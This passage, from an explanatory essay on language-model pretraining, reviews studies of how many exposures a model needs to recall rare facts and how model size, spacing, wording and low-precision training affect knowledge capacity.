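The plateau in the second phase lasted longer when there were more people. On the curve that Zucchet and colleagues fitted, it ended after about 750 updates with 10,000 people and about 4,800 with 100,000. They consider two explanations. The parameters may have reached a nearly flat region of the loss, where gradients give little direction, or the model may need to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. The second fits the longer plateaus better, since each person appears less often in a larger population.

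The network was changing internally during the plateau, even though the loss was not. Attention sets how much information each position in the text takes from each earlier token. In a model that can recall facts, early attention layers gather the parts of a person's name. The middle layers then work like a lookup table, supplying what the model has stored under that name, and late attention layers select the attribute the sentence calls for. Until the late layers learn to do this, an error about the organist's birth date mostly adjusts parameters connected with phrases like "was born on" and barely changes those connected with the name.

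To find out when these circuits form, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved copies along the way. They trained a new model from scratch, but replaced its attention patterns with those from one of the copies. Patterns from later in the plateau generally made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the new model's plateau. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 updates were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage, attention went mainly to the words that identify the type of attribute, which help predict a typical university but not a particular person's.

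This suggests that one reason models learn regularities first is that they can store individual facts efficiently only after forming a recall circuit, which is itself a regularity because the same procedure works for every person. This reason has little to do with how much code each pattern saves. In another experiment, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on a small group of people before introducing the rest. When the population was large, the model learned more facts overall, as we would expect if the circuits it formed for the first group also worked for everyone else.

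A real corpus contains so many names and dates that these circuits probably form early in pretraining. If so, the model would not go through a new plateau before learning about an organist who first appears halfway through. The three phases are therefore a better explanation for why the model learns general statistics before it starts to recall facts than for why it takes so long to learn one particular fact.

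### Frequency and compressibility

Two explanations for the early learning of regularities are easy to confuse. The frequency explanation is that a model learns a pattern early if it helps to predict many tokens, whatever kind of pattern it is. The compressibility explanation is that a model learns early what it can store as a short rule, and late what it has to store case by case. Both predict that a model learns verb agreement before obscure birth dates, but they make different predictions for the other two cells of this table.

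| | Regularity | Contingent fact |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Agreement of verb and subject. Frequency predicts early learning, and so does compressibility. | The capital of France. Frequency predicts early learning, compressibility late. |
| Rare | Grammar of a language with little text. Frequency predicts late learning, compressibility early. | An obscure birth date. Frequency predicts late learning, and so does compressibility. |

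Premise 2, read literally, implies that a model should learn a frequent fact before a rarer regularity. Suppose a language has ten million tokens in the corpus and its agreement rule saves one bit on 1% of them, or 100,000 bits in all. If knowing the capital of France saves five bits in 200,000 places, it saves a million bits. The model should then learn the capital before the agreement rule.

The explanations are hard to separate in ordinary text because a rule that covers many cases is usually also frequent. Different sentences can be exposures to the same rule, as "the dogs bark" and "the trains run late" are to verb agreement. Separating the explanations requires experiments that vary how many cases a rule covers while holding its frequency fixed, or the reverse.

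The biographies isolate the effect of frequency because all the facts in them are of the same few kinds. Models learned the facts about frequently mentioned people first. Zucchet and colleagues found that a moderately unequal distribution shortened the plateau, but that the rarest people then slowed the later phase. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports related evidence from trained models. When researchers shrank or damaged these models, facts with more frequent answers survived better. In one answer format, the median rank correlation between an answer's frequency and its survival was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions. These results don't measure the order of learning, but they do suggest that models store frequent facts more robustly.

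Other experiments vary complexity instead. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) reports on networks trained on artificial languages generated by finite-state automata, machines that move between a limited number of states and emit a symbol at each move. The networks' predictions were less accurate for languages with longer strings and for automata of higher rank, meaning roughly those with more independent patterns of next-symbol probabilities. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) reports that networks have more trouble with languages in which the last few symbols leave more uncertainty about the next one. The complexity of a rule thus affects how well a network learns it, even when the training text contains only one language.

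The evidence on facts is mixed. Pan and colleagues found that when everyone appeared equally often in the biographies, small models learned attributes with few likely values, such as a person's major, more easily than attributes with many. Compressibility predicts this, since a choice from a short list takes fewer bits to store.

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, found the opposite with random strings. They showed models the same string of 1,024 letters a hundred times, using alphabets of 2 to 26 letters. The models first learned which letters to expect and guessed among them, much as in the plateau with the biographies, and then memorised the string. Strings from small alphabets were easier to guess but slower to memorise. Two of the models fully memorised strings from the 26-letter alphabet but not from the 2-letter one, although the former take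 about 4,800 bits to store and the latter only 1,024. Strings that used all 26 letters but were mostly "a" were also slower to memorise, so the difference came from how predictable the letters were, not from the size of the alphabet.

Speicher and colleagues have no firm explanation for this, but it is compatible with premise 2. Memorising a letter reduces the loss by 4.7 bits for the large alphabet and only 1 bit for the small one, so the gradients may favour the less predictable string. The result may differ from the biographies because of model size. A model with millions of parameters has limited capacity to store facts about 400,000 people, so it matters how much storage each fact needs. A model with a billion parameters can easily store one string of 1,024 letters.

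Published training runs allow a comparison similar to one these experiments lack, between the grammar of a rare language and a common fact. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Copying came first, then simple operations on text and changes of word form, such as "run" to "running". Simple world knowledge, including countries' capitals, came later, and multistep arithmetic later still. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

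Both explanations predict that models learn word forms before capital cities. That models also learn capital cities before multistep arithmetic is harder to explain by compressibility, because the rules of arithmetic are short and cover endlessly many cases. Frequency may be part of the reason, but Liu and colleagues didn't count how often each skill appears in the training text. Another part is probably that some skills depend on others. In 54 of 76 cases, a task that combined simpler ones emerged no earlier than its components.

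Premise 2 therefore needs a condition. A network tends to learn first the patterns that most reduce the total code length of the corpus, provided it has already learned the skills those patterns depend on. Most regularities fit this description better than most facts do, but a model may well learn the capital of France before it learns long multiplication.

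## How many times a model must see a fact

A corpus may mention a capital city many thousands of times but the village organist's birth date only twice. Premise 3 implies that two exposures are too few, because a model needs repeated exposures to store a fact that nothing else predicts. To find out how many exposures it needs, some researchers count how often real facts appear in a corpus, and others add invented facts to the training text a known number of times.

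### Counting documents

Kandpal and colleagues made the best-known early count by matching trivia questions with documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. They found these documents by running an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. An entity linker attaches a standard identifier to each name it recognises, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as one person.

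It matters that the same document mentions both the entity in the question and the answer. Among questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both, accuracy didn't depend on how many documents mentioned each one. A model apparently won't learn where Dante was born from text about Dante and text about Florence, however much there is, unless some of it mentions both. Given premise 3, we would expect this of a fact that the model has to store separately.

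In the hand check, only a third of the matched documents held enough to answer the question, so ten of them might amount to three or four exposures. The count can also be too low, because one document can state a fact several times and the linker misses some names. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero, which they took to be linking errors, so we can't tell how much of BLOOM's 25% accuracy at about ten documents comes from guessing.

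Questions about rare facts could also just be harder. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues looked at the accuracy of human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did language models when the researchers put the right paragraph in the prompt. The models' trouble with rare facts is therefore a problem of recall. (Kandpal and colleagues also deleted relevant documents and retrained a model, and the results suggest that the link between document count and accuracy is causal.)

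### A gain at each exposure, and its decay

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, directly measured the effect of a single exposure to a fact, which correlations across a finished model don't reveal. They used OLMo, an open model whose developers publish copies saved during training and the exact order of the training text. Other researchers can therefore resume training from any of these copies and change the text that comes next.

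Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They put the passages into OLMo's training batches, each of which holds about four million tokens. The model saw forty passages once. It saw the other eighty ten times each, with 100 updates between exposures. Half of those eighty kept identical wording, and the other half appeared in different paraphrases. Ordinary training then continued without the passages.

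After every update, the researchers measured the log probability the model gave to the last few words of 1,800 test sentences. Some were copied from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements. The log probability rose soon after each exposure and then began to fall. It rose most for the copied sentences and least for the ones that required combining statements. The first exposure to a passage produced the largest gain, and later ones produced smaller gains of roughly equal size.

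The model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure to a new fact than the one with 1 billion. Surprisingly, copies of the larger model saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training all gained about the same amount.

To describe the decay, Chang and colleagues calculated the fraction R of the total gain that remained t updates after the peak that followed the last exposure. The decline was close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

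R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the copy saved after 500 billion tokens, with paraphrased passages and copied test sentences, the constant a was 0.21. Each tenfold increase in elapsed updates therefore costs 21 percentage points of the gain. About 58% is left after 100 updates and 37% after 1,000. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the line they fitted is logarithmic.)

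### The learnability threshold

If the line continues downwards, it eventually reaches zero, and the model has lost everything it gained. Chang and colleagues call the interval at which this happens the learnability threshold. The model never learns a fact whose exposures are further apart than this, however long training lasts, because each gain disappears before the next exposure. When exposures are closer together, the gains add up, and the fact may eventually become probable enough for the model to produce it.

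For the larger OLMo model, the fitted lines reach zero after roughly 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens (10^10.86 to 10^12.06), depending on the saved copy, the type of test sentence and whether the wording changed between exposures. To keep the gaps between exposures no longer than these intervals, a fact spaced evenly through a corpus of ten trillion tokens would have to appear between about 9 and 140 times. For the two later copies of the smaller model, it would have to appear between about 75 and 780 times.

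These numbers are extrapolations. Chang and colleagues followed the decay for about 1,500 updates, but the lines for the larger model reach zero only after 17,000 to 270,000. If forgetting levelled off after, say, 10,000 updates, there might be no threshold. Chang and colleagues call the threshold theoretical and expect it to vary with the type of fact, for example with how many related or conflicting statements the corpus contains.

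The threshold also depends on the training set-up. When the researchers cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, the larger model's gains faded much sooner, and their lines reached zero after about 2 to 9 billion tokens. A fact would then need about 1,100 to 5,900 evenly spaced exposures in the same ten-trillion-token corpus.

Even if the extrapolation is right, staying within the threshold means only that some of the gain survives until the next exposure. Suppose the gains from different exposures are equal and fade independently along the line with a = 0.21. If a fact appears ten times as often as the threshold requires, then just before each new exposure, what remains of its earlier gains adds up to about 0.7 of a fresh gain. If it appears a hundred times as often, the total is about nine fresh gains. A model might therefore need many more exposures to recall a fact than the 9 to 140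 that keep the gain from vanishing. Chang and colleagues did not test at what point the model would give the fact as an answer.

### Facts in Wikipedia

More recent studies have counted exposures more carefully than Kandpal and colleagues could. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on English Wikipedia after labelling its mentions of people, places and other entities, including indirect ones such as "the team". The labels also distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team. At least 97% of the passages retrieved using the labels were about the right entity, even deep in the list of results. That share fell to 84% for a search on exact names and to 27% for one that ignored capital letters and included alternative names.

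Gottesman and colleagues tested a model with 1 billion parameters on PopQA every 20,000 updates. They counted a fact as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right between consecutive tests, and as forgotten if it changed from right to wrong. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 passages between tests, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000.

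A few exposures can thus be enough, though even a thousand don't guarantee that a model will know a fact. The 8% probably overstates how often one to ten exposures are enough, because it counts only the exposures in a single interval. A fact with five exposures in one interval may have had twenty in earlier ones. Some of the new correct answers may also be lucky guesses, since questions about a person's religion or a town's country have few plausible answers. A model can only forget facts it knew, and it knew far more of the common ones, which makes its forgetting of common facts less surprising. The LMEnt models answered only about 7% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose two entities often appeared together.

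Some exposures to a fact also help more than others. For facts in more than 1,000 passages, Gottesman and colleagues found that correct answers were associated with a higher share of training updates in which the text explicitly named both entities in the fact. A sentence that says "he" was born "there" may help recall less than one that names the person and the place.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, also trained eight models on Wikipedia, with 172 to 432 million parameters. They counted each sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact as one exposure to that fact. To test a fact, they wrote one statement for each possible answer and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability. The models chose correctly for 26% to 33% of facts with fewer than 1,024 exposures, and for 79% to 89% of facts with more.

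There was no sharp boundary between the two groups. Christoph and colleagues fitted a smooth curve for the probability of a correct choice after x exposures:

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α, which measures how efficiently a model learns, ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. For the most efficient model, the curve predicts 12% accuracy with no exposures, 34% with 10, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The curve fits poorly at high exposure counts, since the same model answered correctly for 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 matches. Still, because accuracy rises gradually, the number of exposures a model needs to begin recalling a fact reliably (the exposure threshold) depends on how much reliability we require. Christoph and colleagues doubt that a model learns a fact at a single moment, because it may answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later, or infer the answer from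 related facts.

### Invented facts at controlled counts

A model may be able to guess real facts. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote each fact into many differently worded documents, mixed these into the training text, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

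In their main experiments, Gaber and colleagues varied how often models saw a fact, using 0, 20, 100 and 1,000 exposures in each of two languages. The models had 360 million and 7 billion parameters. Models that had never seen a fact did no better than chance. Accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 100 exposures to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10 to 100.

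These experiments also show that seeing a fact in one language may barely improve a model's accuracy on it in another. Gaber and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each exposure raises accuracy in the same language and in the other language. In the smaller model, trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language raised accuracy 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question. At that rate, it takes about 110 Arabic documents to match the effect of one English document. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

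The tokens seem to be the cause. The researchers trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, and the model carried over essentially nothing from one to the other. When they tied half of each token's internal representation to that of its counterpart, transfer rose to about 83%. A Russian page about the organist would therefore probably do little to help the model answer in English, but a German page might help more, because German shares an alphabet and many tokens with English.

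Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, provide the most detailed recent measurements for facts seen only a few times. They wrote biographies of invented people, each of whom appeared 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 256 times in training. In one set of runs, they trained only on biographies. In another, they mixed biographies of 20,000 people into educational web pages, where they made up 7.2% of a billion tokens. To test recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence from the training text and checked the first token of its answer.

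Models trained with the web text rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Their recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to 100. But a network of the same design trained only on biographies recalled about half of the facts it had seen one to eight times.

Much of this difference may come from spacing. Training on biographies alone took about 2,000 updates, so a fact with eight exposures came up every 250 updates on average. Training with web text took about 30,500 updates, so eight exposures were about 3,800 updates apart, and it took about 100 exposures to bring the gap down to 300. We would expect this difference if the gains from each exposure fade, as Chang and colleagues found. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spacing, because the web text also gave the network much else to learn.

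### Rare facts and 4-bit training

Lu and Zhang mainly wanted to find out whether lower-precision arithmetic makes facts harder to learn. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and developers can speed this up by storing the numbers in fewer bits. The usual 16-bit format is BF16. Nvidia's newer NVFP4 uses 4 bits, which allow only 16 codes per number, so every multiplication includes rounding errors. Developers usually judge such formats by whether the final loss is close to that of a 16-bit run.

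Lu and Zhang compared how many exposures 4-bit and 16-bit models needed for the same recall. After equal amounts of training text, the 4-bit model needed 1.32 times as many with biographies alone and 1.52 times as many with web text, although its loss was only 0.5% and 2% higher. It still needed about 1.2 times as many when compared with a 16-bit model from earlier in training with the same loss. A fact that takes 40 exposures to learn in 16-bit training would therefore take between 48 and 61 in 4-bit training.

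Some of this gap comes from rounding errors during the test. When Lu and Zhang ran the 4-bit models with 16-bit multiplications, the figures after training on equal amounts of text fell to 1.26 and 1.30. At equal loss on web text, the figure fell to 1.11, with a margin of error that included no difference. The evidence for slower learning is therefore stronger at equal amounts of text than at equal loss.

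The loss barely reflects the problem because it gives common facts more weight. In the biography test text, people appeared as often as they did in training, so half of the tokens that stated facts were about people with 256 exposures, whose facts both models could recall. The 4-bit model's extra loss on the tokens that stated facts was 0.32 nats when every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 when facts were weighted by frequency. The same imbalance leads models to learn frequent patterns first, and it means two models with nearly the same loss can differ noticeably in how many rare facts they can recall.

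Lu and Zhang traced part of the increase in exposures to noise in the gradients. Calculating only the gradients with 4-bit numbers raised the loss by about 0.1%, but the model needed 13% more exposures. Adding random noise of similar size and shape to 16-bit gradients had nearly the same effect, even though the noise averaged out to zero. Noise makes the gradients look larger, so Adam takes smaller steps and each exposure moves the parameters less. If the noise's average squared size is r times the gradient's for every parameter, their model of this effect predicts √(1 + r) times as many exposures. Noise as large as the gradients would require about 1.4 times as many.

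Raising the learning rate, which should make up for smaller steps, didn't reduce the number of extra exposures needed. The noise also makes each step less accurate, and in an experiment with doubled noise this accounted for about two-thirds of the extra exposures. An adapted version of Nvidia's published training recipe closed 60% of the gap in loss on biographies but only 42% of the gap in exposures. Lu and Zhang simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on ordinary hardware and used networks with fewer than 100 million parameters, so we don't know whether the effect is as large in the models that companies release.

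### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Parameters | Training text | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | 176 billion | Large multilingual corpus | Exact answer to a trivia question | 25% at about 10 documents, over 55% at about 10,000 |
| Chang and colleagues | 7 billion | Web text and other sources, with invented passages | Some gain in log probability lasts until the next exposure | 9 to 140 exposures in ten trillion tokens (extrapolated) |
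| Gottesman and colleagues | 1 billion | Wikipedia | Answer changes from wrong to right within 20,000 updates | 8% of facts in 1 to 10 passages |
| Christoph and colleagues | 172 to 432 million | Wikipedia | True statement is more probable than the alternatives | 26–33% below 1,024 matches, 79–89% above |
| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million and 7 billion | Web text with invented facts | Multiple choice | Chance at 0, then a roughly logarithmic rise |
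| Lu and Zhang | About 40 million | Web text with invented biographies | First token of the answer | 20% to 80% recall between about 10 and 100 exposures |
| Lu and Zhang | About 30 million | Invented biographies only | First token of the answer | About half of facts with 1 to 8 exposures |
| Pan and colleagues | 7 million | Invented biographies only | Correct answer | Wrong below 508 exposures |

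The results range from fewer than ten exposures to more than a thousand, partly because the studies measure different things. A lasting gain in log probability is a much weaker result than a correct answer. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and completing a familiar sentence is easier than answering a trivia question. The studies also count exposures differently. Lu and Zhang know exactly how often each biography appeared, whereas a sentence matched in Wikipedia may mention a company and a city without saying that the company is based there.

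Model size matters too, as the tiny network with the threshold of 508 suggests. But differences in training length are the biggest obstacle to applying one study's number to another. Lu and Zhang's range is 10 to 100 exposures in a billion tokens. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the range stays the same if the number of exposures matters. If the share of the text matters, it becomes 100,000 to a million. If the number of updates between exposures matters, and each batch holds four million tokens as OLMo's do, it becomes roughly 800 to 8,000.

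The decay that Chang and colleagues measured suggests that the spacing between exposures matters, but large models seem to do better than the last calculation implies. BLOOM trained on hundreds of billions of tokens and still correctly answered a quarter of the questions that had about ten matching documents, though some of those answers may have been guesses. No experiment with controlled exposures used a model with more than 7 billion parameters, so we don't know how many exposures the largest current models need.

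### Memorization from a single document

Models can sometimes reproduce text after far fewer exposures than most of these figures suggest. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output strings that appeared in only one document of its training text. One was a random-looking sequence of 87 characters, which the model must have stored because no general rule could have produced it.

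This shows that a model can learn a fact that appears in only one document. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn from a single exposure, because the 87-character sequence appeared ten times in its document. Likewise, a genealogy page that gives the organist's birth date in the title, a family tree and a table provides three exposures but counts as only one document.

The passages that OLMo saw only once come closer to testing a single exposure. They produced a clear gain, which later faded. The gain was larger for the original sentences than for paraphrases. Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities, so we don't know whether the model could have written out any of the sentences. The timing of an exposure probably matters. On the fitted line with a = 0.21, more than a third of the gain remains after 1,000 updates, so a page seen near the end of training could affect the final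 model much more than the same page seen near the beginning.

Reproducing a text is also different from recalling a fact. A model might continue the organist's page word for word from its opening lines, yet fail to give the organist's date of birth when asked. Researchers who extract training data search for successes, so a list of memorized strings doesn't tell us what share of the strings that appear in only one document a model has memorized. For facts, that share is probably low, at least in small models, given the low recall of facts with eight or fewer exposures in Lu and Zhang's web text.

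Premise 3 is therefore generally true. A model usually needs repeated exposures to recall an arbitrary fact, but the number varies with the model, the spacing between exposures and the wording, and occasionally one document is enough. Two genealogy pages will probably not teach a model the organist's birth date, but someone who needs to be certain that the model doesn't know it would still have to find and remove both pages.

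## What raises or lowers the number of exposures needed

The number of exposures a model needs depends partly on its size, since a larger model has more room for facts, and partly on how varied the wording is. Seeing a fact in several wordings can teach a model more than seeing one wording many times. Both factors determine how many pages a filter can miss before the model learns the fact.

### Bits per parameter

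Knowledge capacity is the number of bits of factual knowledge a model can store, usually given per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured it in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million invented people. They drew each person's details at random from 67,200 dates of birth, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two genders. Choosing one value from each list takes 47.6 bits, so a model that knows the lists but not the person has a loss of 47.6 bits, called the no-knowledge baseline. If a model's loss on these values is 10 bits, it has stored the other 37.6.

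Only the words that state facts count. Phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" also add to the loss, but predicting them isn't knowledge of the person. The names do count, because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in the data. The capacity ratio, in bits per parameter, is

R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − L_name) + (47.6 − L_value)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names, P is the number of parameters, and the two L terms are the average losses per person, in bits, on the name and on the other details. For 10 million people, even a perfect model has a loss of about 23 bits on each name, since it can't predict whose biography comes next. That leaves about 4 bits of credit for the name and 51.6 bits per person in all, so the whole data set holds about 516 million bits.

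After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. These figures held for both deep and shallow models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. This suggests that facts that fill a model after 1,000 exposures should fit into one twice as large after only 100.

Other training conditions also matter more when exposures are few. The GPT-2 and Llama network designs stored about the same amount after 1,000 exposures, but after 100, GPT-2's stored up to 1.3 times as much. Irrelevant text had a far greater effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of it for every token of useful biography, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures but only 1.3 at 1,000. Putting the same special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss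 at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. A web address at the top of a page could work the same way, by marking which sources are useful. Dilution by irrelevant text may also help explain why the models Lu and Zhang trained on web text needed more exposures than those they trained on biographies alone.

### What the different figures count

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) reported a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string 704. Since no rule can predict the strings, a model that encodes them in fewer bits must have stored the difference. They kept adding strings until the total a model stored stopped rising.

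The 3.6-bit figure includes everything that helps the model continue a string. Allen-Zhu and Li's 2-bit figure includes only facts, although their model also had to learn the wording of the sentences that contained them. They also checked that the model could answer questions about those facts. Their figure is therefore a better guide to factual recall than the 3.6-bit figure, which is closer to a limit on raw storage.

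Repetition affected raw storage too. With 8 million strings, one model was trained on each string about 256 times and stored little more than half as much as it did with smaller sets. Morris and colleagues expected the amount stored to keep rising with more training.

Neither figure holds for every network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to another family of small networks and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. Doubling numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the estimate of Morris and colleagues only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li could round a trained model's parameters to 8 bits with almost no loss of facts, but rounding them to 4 bits cut its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

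Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier researchers underestimated how much a transformer can store because they trained too briefly and tuned their training settings too little. Basareh's team looked for the smallest one-layer network that could learn every fact in a random set of triples, such as "Paris, capital of, France", with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. As the sets grew from 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed (how many numbers represent each token inside the network) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

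The facts still needed substantial storage, because each new person or place also added a row to the table of token representations, which Basareh and colleagues counted separately. The information in a set of random facts grows at least in proportion to their number, so in the larger sets most of it must have been in the table. A commercial model can't gain storage this way, because it has a fixed vocabulary and builds most names from several tokens. Rare facts also get fewer than 40,000 exposures.

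At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, or about 280 million facts of 50 bits each. (In the invented biographies, all the facts about one person take up about 50 bits.) At the rate for 100 exposures, the model can hold only 140 million such facts. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, which they put at 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. This is a guess, and for it to be right, the text would have to contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word on average.

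The ceiling is also higher than the capacity available for facts, because the same parameters have to store grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model learns. Even so, a 15-bit birth date would take up only about a billionth of the ceiling.

### Obscure questions and model size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tests how much released models know about obscure real facts, which experiments with invented facts can't show. (Allen-Zhu's co-author is a different Li, Yuanzhi Li.) It uses 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest questions are about things like the year a little-known museum opened, or the research field of a computer scientist whose papers have only a few dozen citations.

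Li sorted the questions into tiers using six "landmark" models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each tier contained the questions that its landmark answered correctly and the next weaker one did not. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, average accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

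Sorting questions by which models can answer them partly guarantees that larger models will score higher, but not that models from 19 developers will fall so close to one line. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, found a similarly close relationship without using obscure questions. The test measured how well 19 open models predicted the next word in well-known texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which every large corpus probably contains many times.

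Li's first version also used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models, and put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found faults in the scoring and the questions. Wrong answers lost points, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to what the paper said. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often. The researchers also found 131 questions that they considered ambiguous or wrong, for example because several scientists shared a name. Correcting both faults cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The researchers still judged the core idea sound.

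The revised version has no penalty for wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions, which slightly improves the fit. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters. That range is too wide for the method to be a good measure of any particular closed model's size, but the link between size and obscure knowledge among open models doesn't depend on such estimates.

Newer models were not noticeably more accurate on factual questions than older models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from no change. Li calculates that the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month if storage of facts had improved as quickly as performance on general benchmarks. The result held in every check the two outside researchers tried. Li's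 explanation is that better training can compress skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters but can't do the same for facts, as we would expect from premise 1.

The questions also show that some facts about famous things are harder to learn than others. For well-known places and institutions, models got 73% of names right but only 47% of founding years. For obscure ones, the gap was much smaller, at 30% and 26%. A page that mentions a famous bridge usually gives its name but seldom the year it opened, so the year gets far fewer exposures. Models also recognised 45% of researchers with distinctive names but only 23% of those with common East Asian names, after Li controlled for citations. When several people share a name, a model has to learn which facts belong to whom, so some of those exposures may teach it little.

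### Trading size for frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of model size and frequency together. They asked 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored how closely each reference matched a real publication. They fitted the scores with

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

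where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ come from the data. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation across models, and 74% to 94% within a single family.

Because the formula adds the two logarithms, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. In straight-line fits, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 in three of the four families, while ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. We can't use these figures to calculate how many exposures a given increase in parameters replaces, because a topic with ten times as many papers mostly has more facts to learn, and each fact may not be mentioned ten times as often.

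Smith and colleagues also suggest why a larger network would need fewer exposures. A network stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them in, so the facts overlap and interfere. The typical interference between two facts is about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions available for facts. A model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. A network with four times as many dimensions has half the interference, so it needs half as many exposures if the signal grows in proportion to the number of exposures. Smith and colleagues offer this argument as motivation for their formula, not as a derivation of it. The argument agrees in direction with Chang and colleagues' finding that a model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion.

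### Older forecasts

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) estimated that learning every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model with a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data, which it called very costly. The largest model in its experiments had half a billion parameters, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of 2,000. Basareh and colleagues point out that recall in those experiments kept improving until about 1,000 passes, but the estimate was based on measurements at only 50 to 200. With longer training, a smaller model might be enough.

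The largest open model in Li's comparison already has 1.6 trillion parameters, so size alone no longer prevents anyone from building such a model. The 100 passes are harder to supply, because ordinary web text mentions most rare facts fewer than 100 times.

Forecasts that extend a straight line from small models can also be far too low. In Li's sixth tier, accuracy among open models rises by only about 8 points for each tenfold increase in size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest, answered 16.5% of the tier's questions correctly without reasoning first. At 8 points per tenfold increase, a model would have to be millions of times larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro to reach 67%, yet GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%.

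The likely reason is that accuracy on questions of similar obscurity follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, and a straight line fitted to the flat beginning of the curve misses the steep part. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the error, because GPT-5.5 may have trained on better sources and because the sixth tier consists of questions that a large open model had got wrong. Still, a forecast based on small models is weak evidence that a rare fact is out of reach for the models developers are training now.

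### Restating a fact

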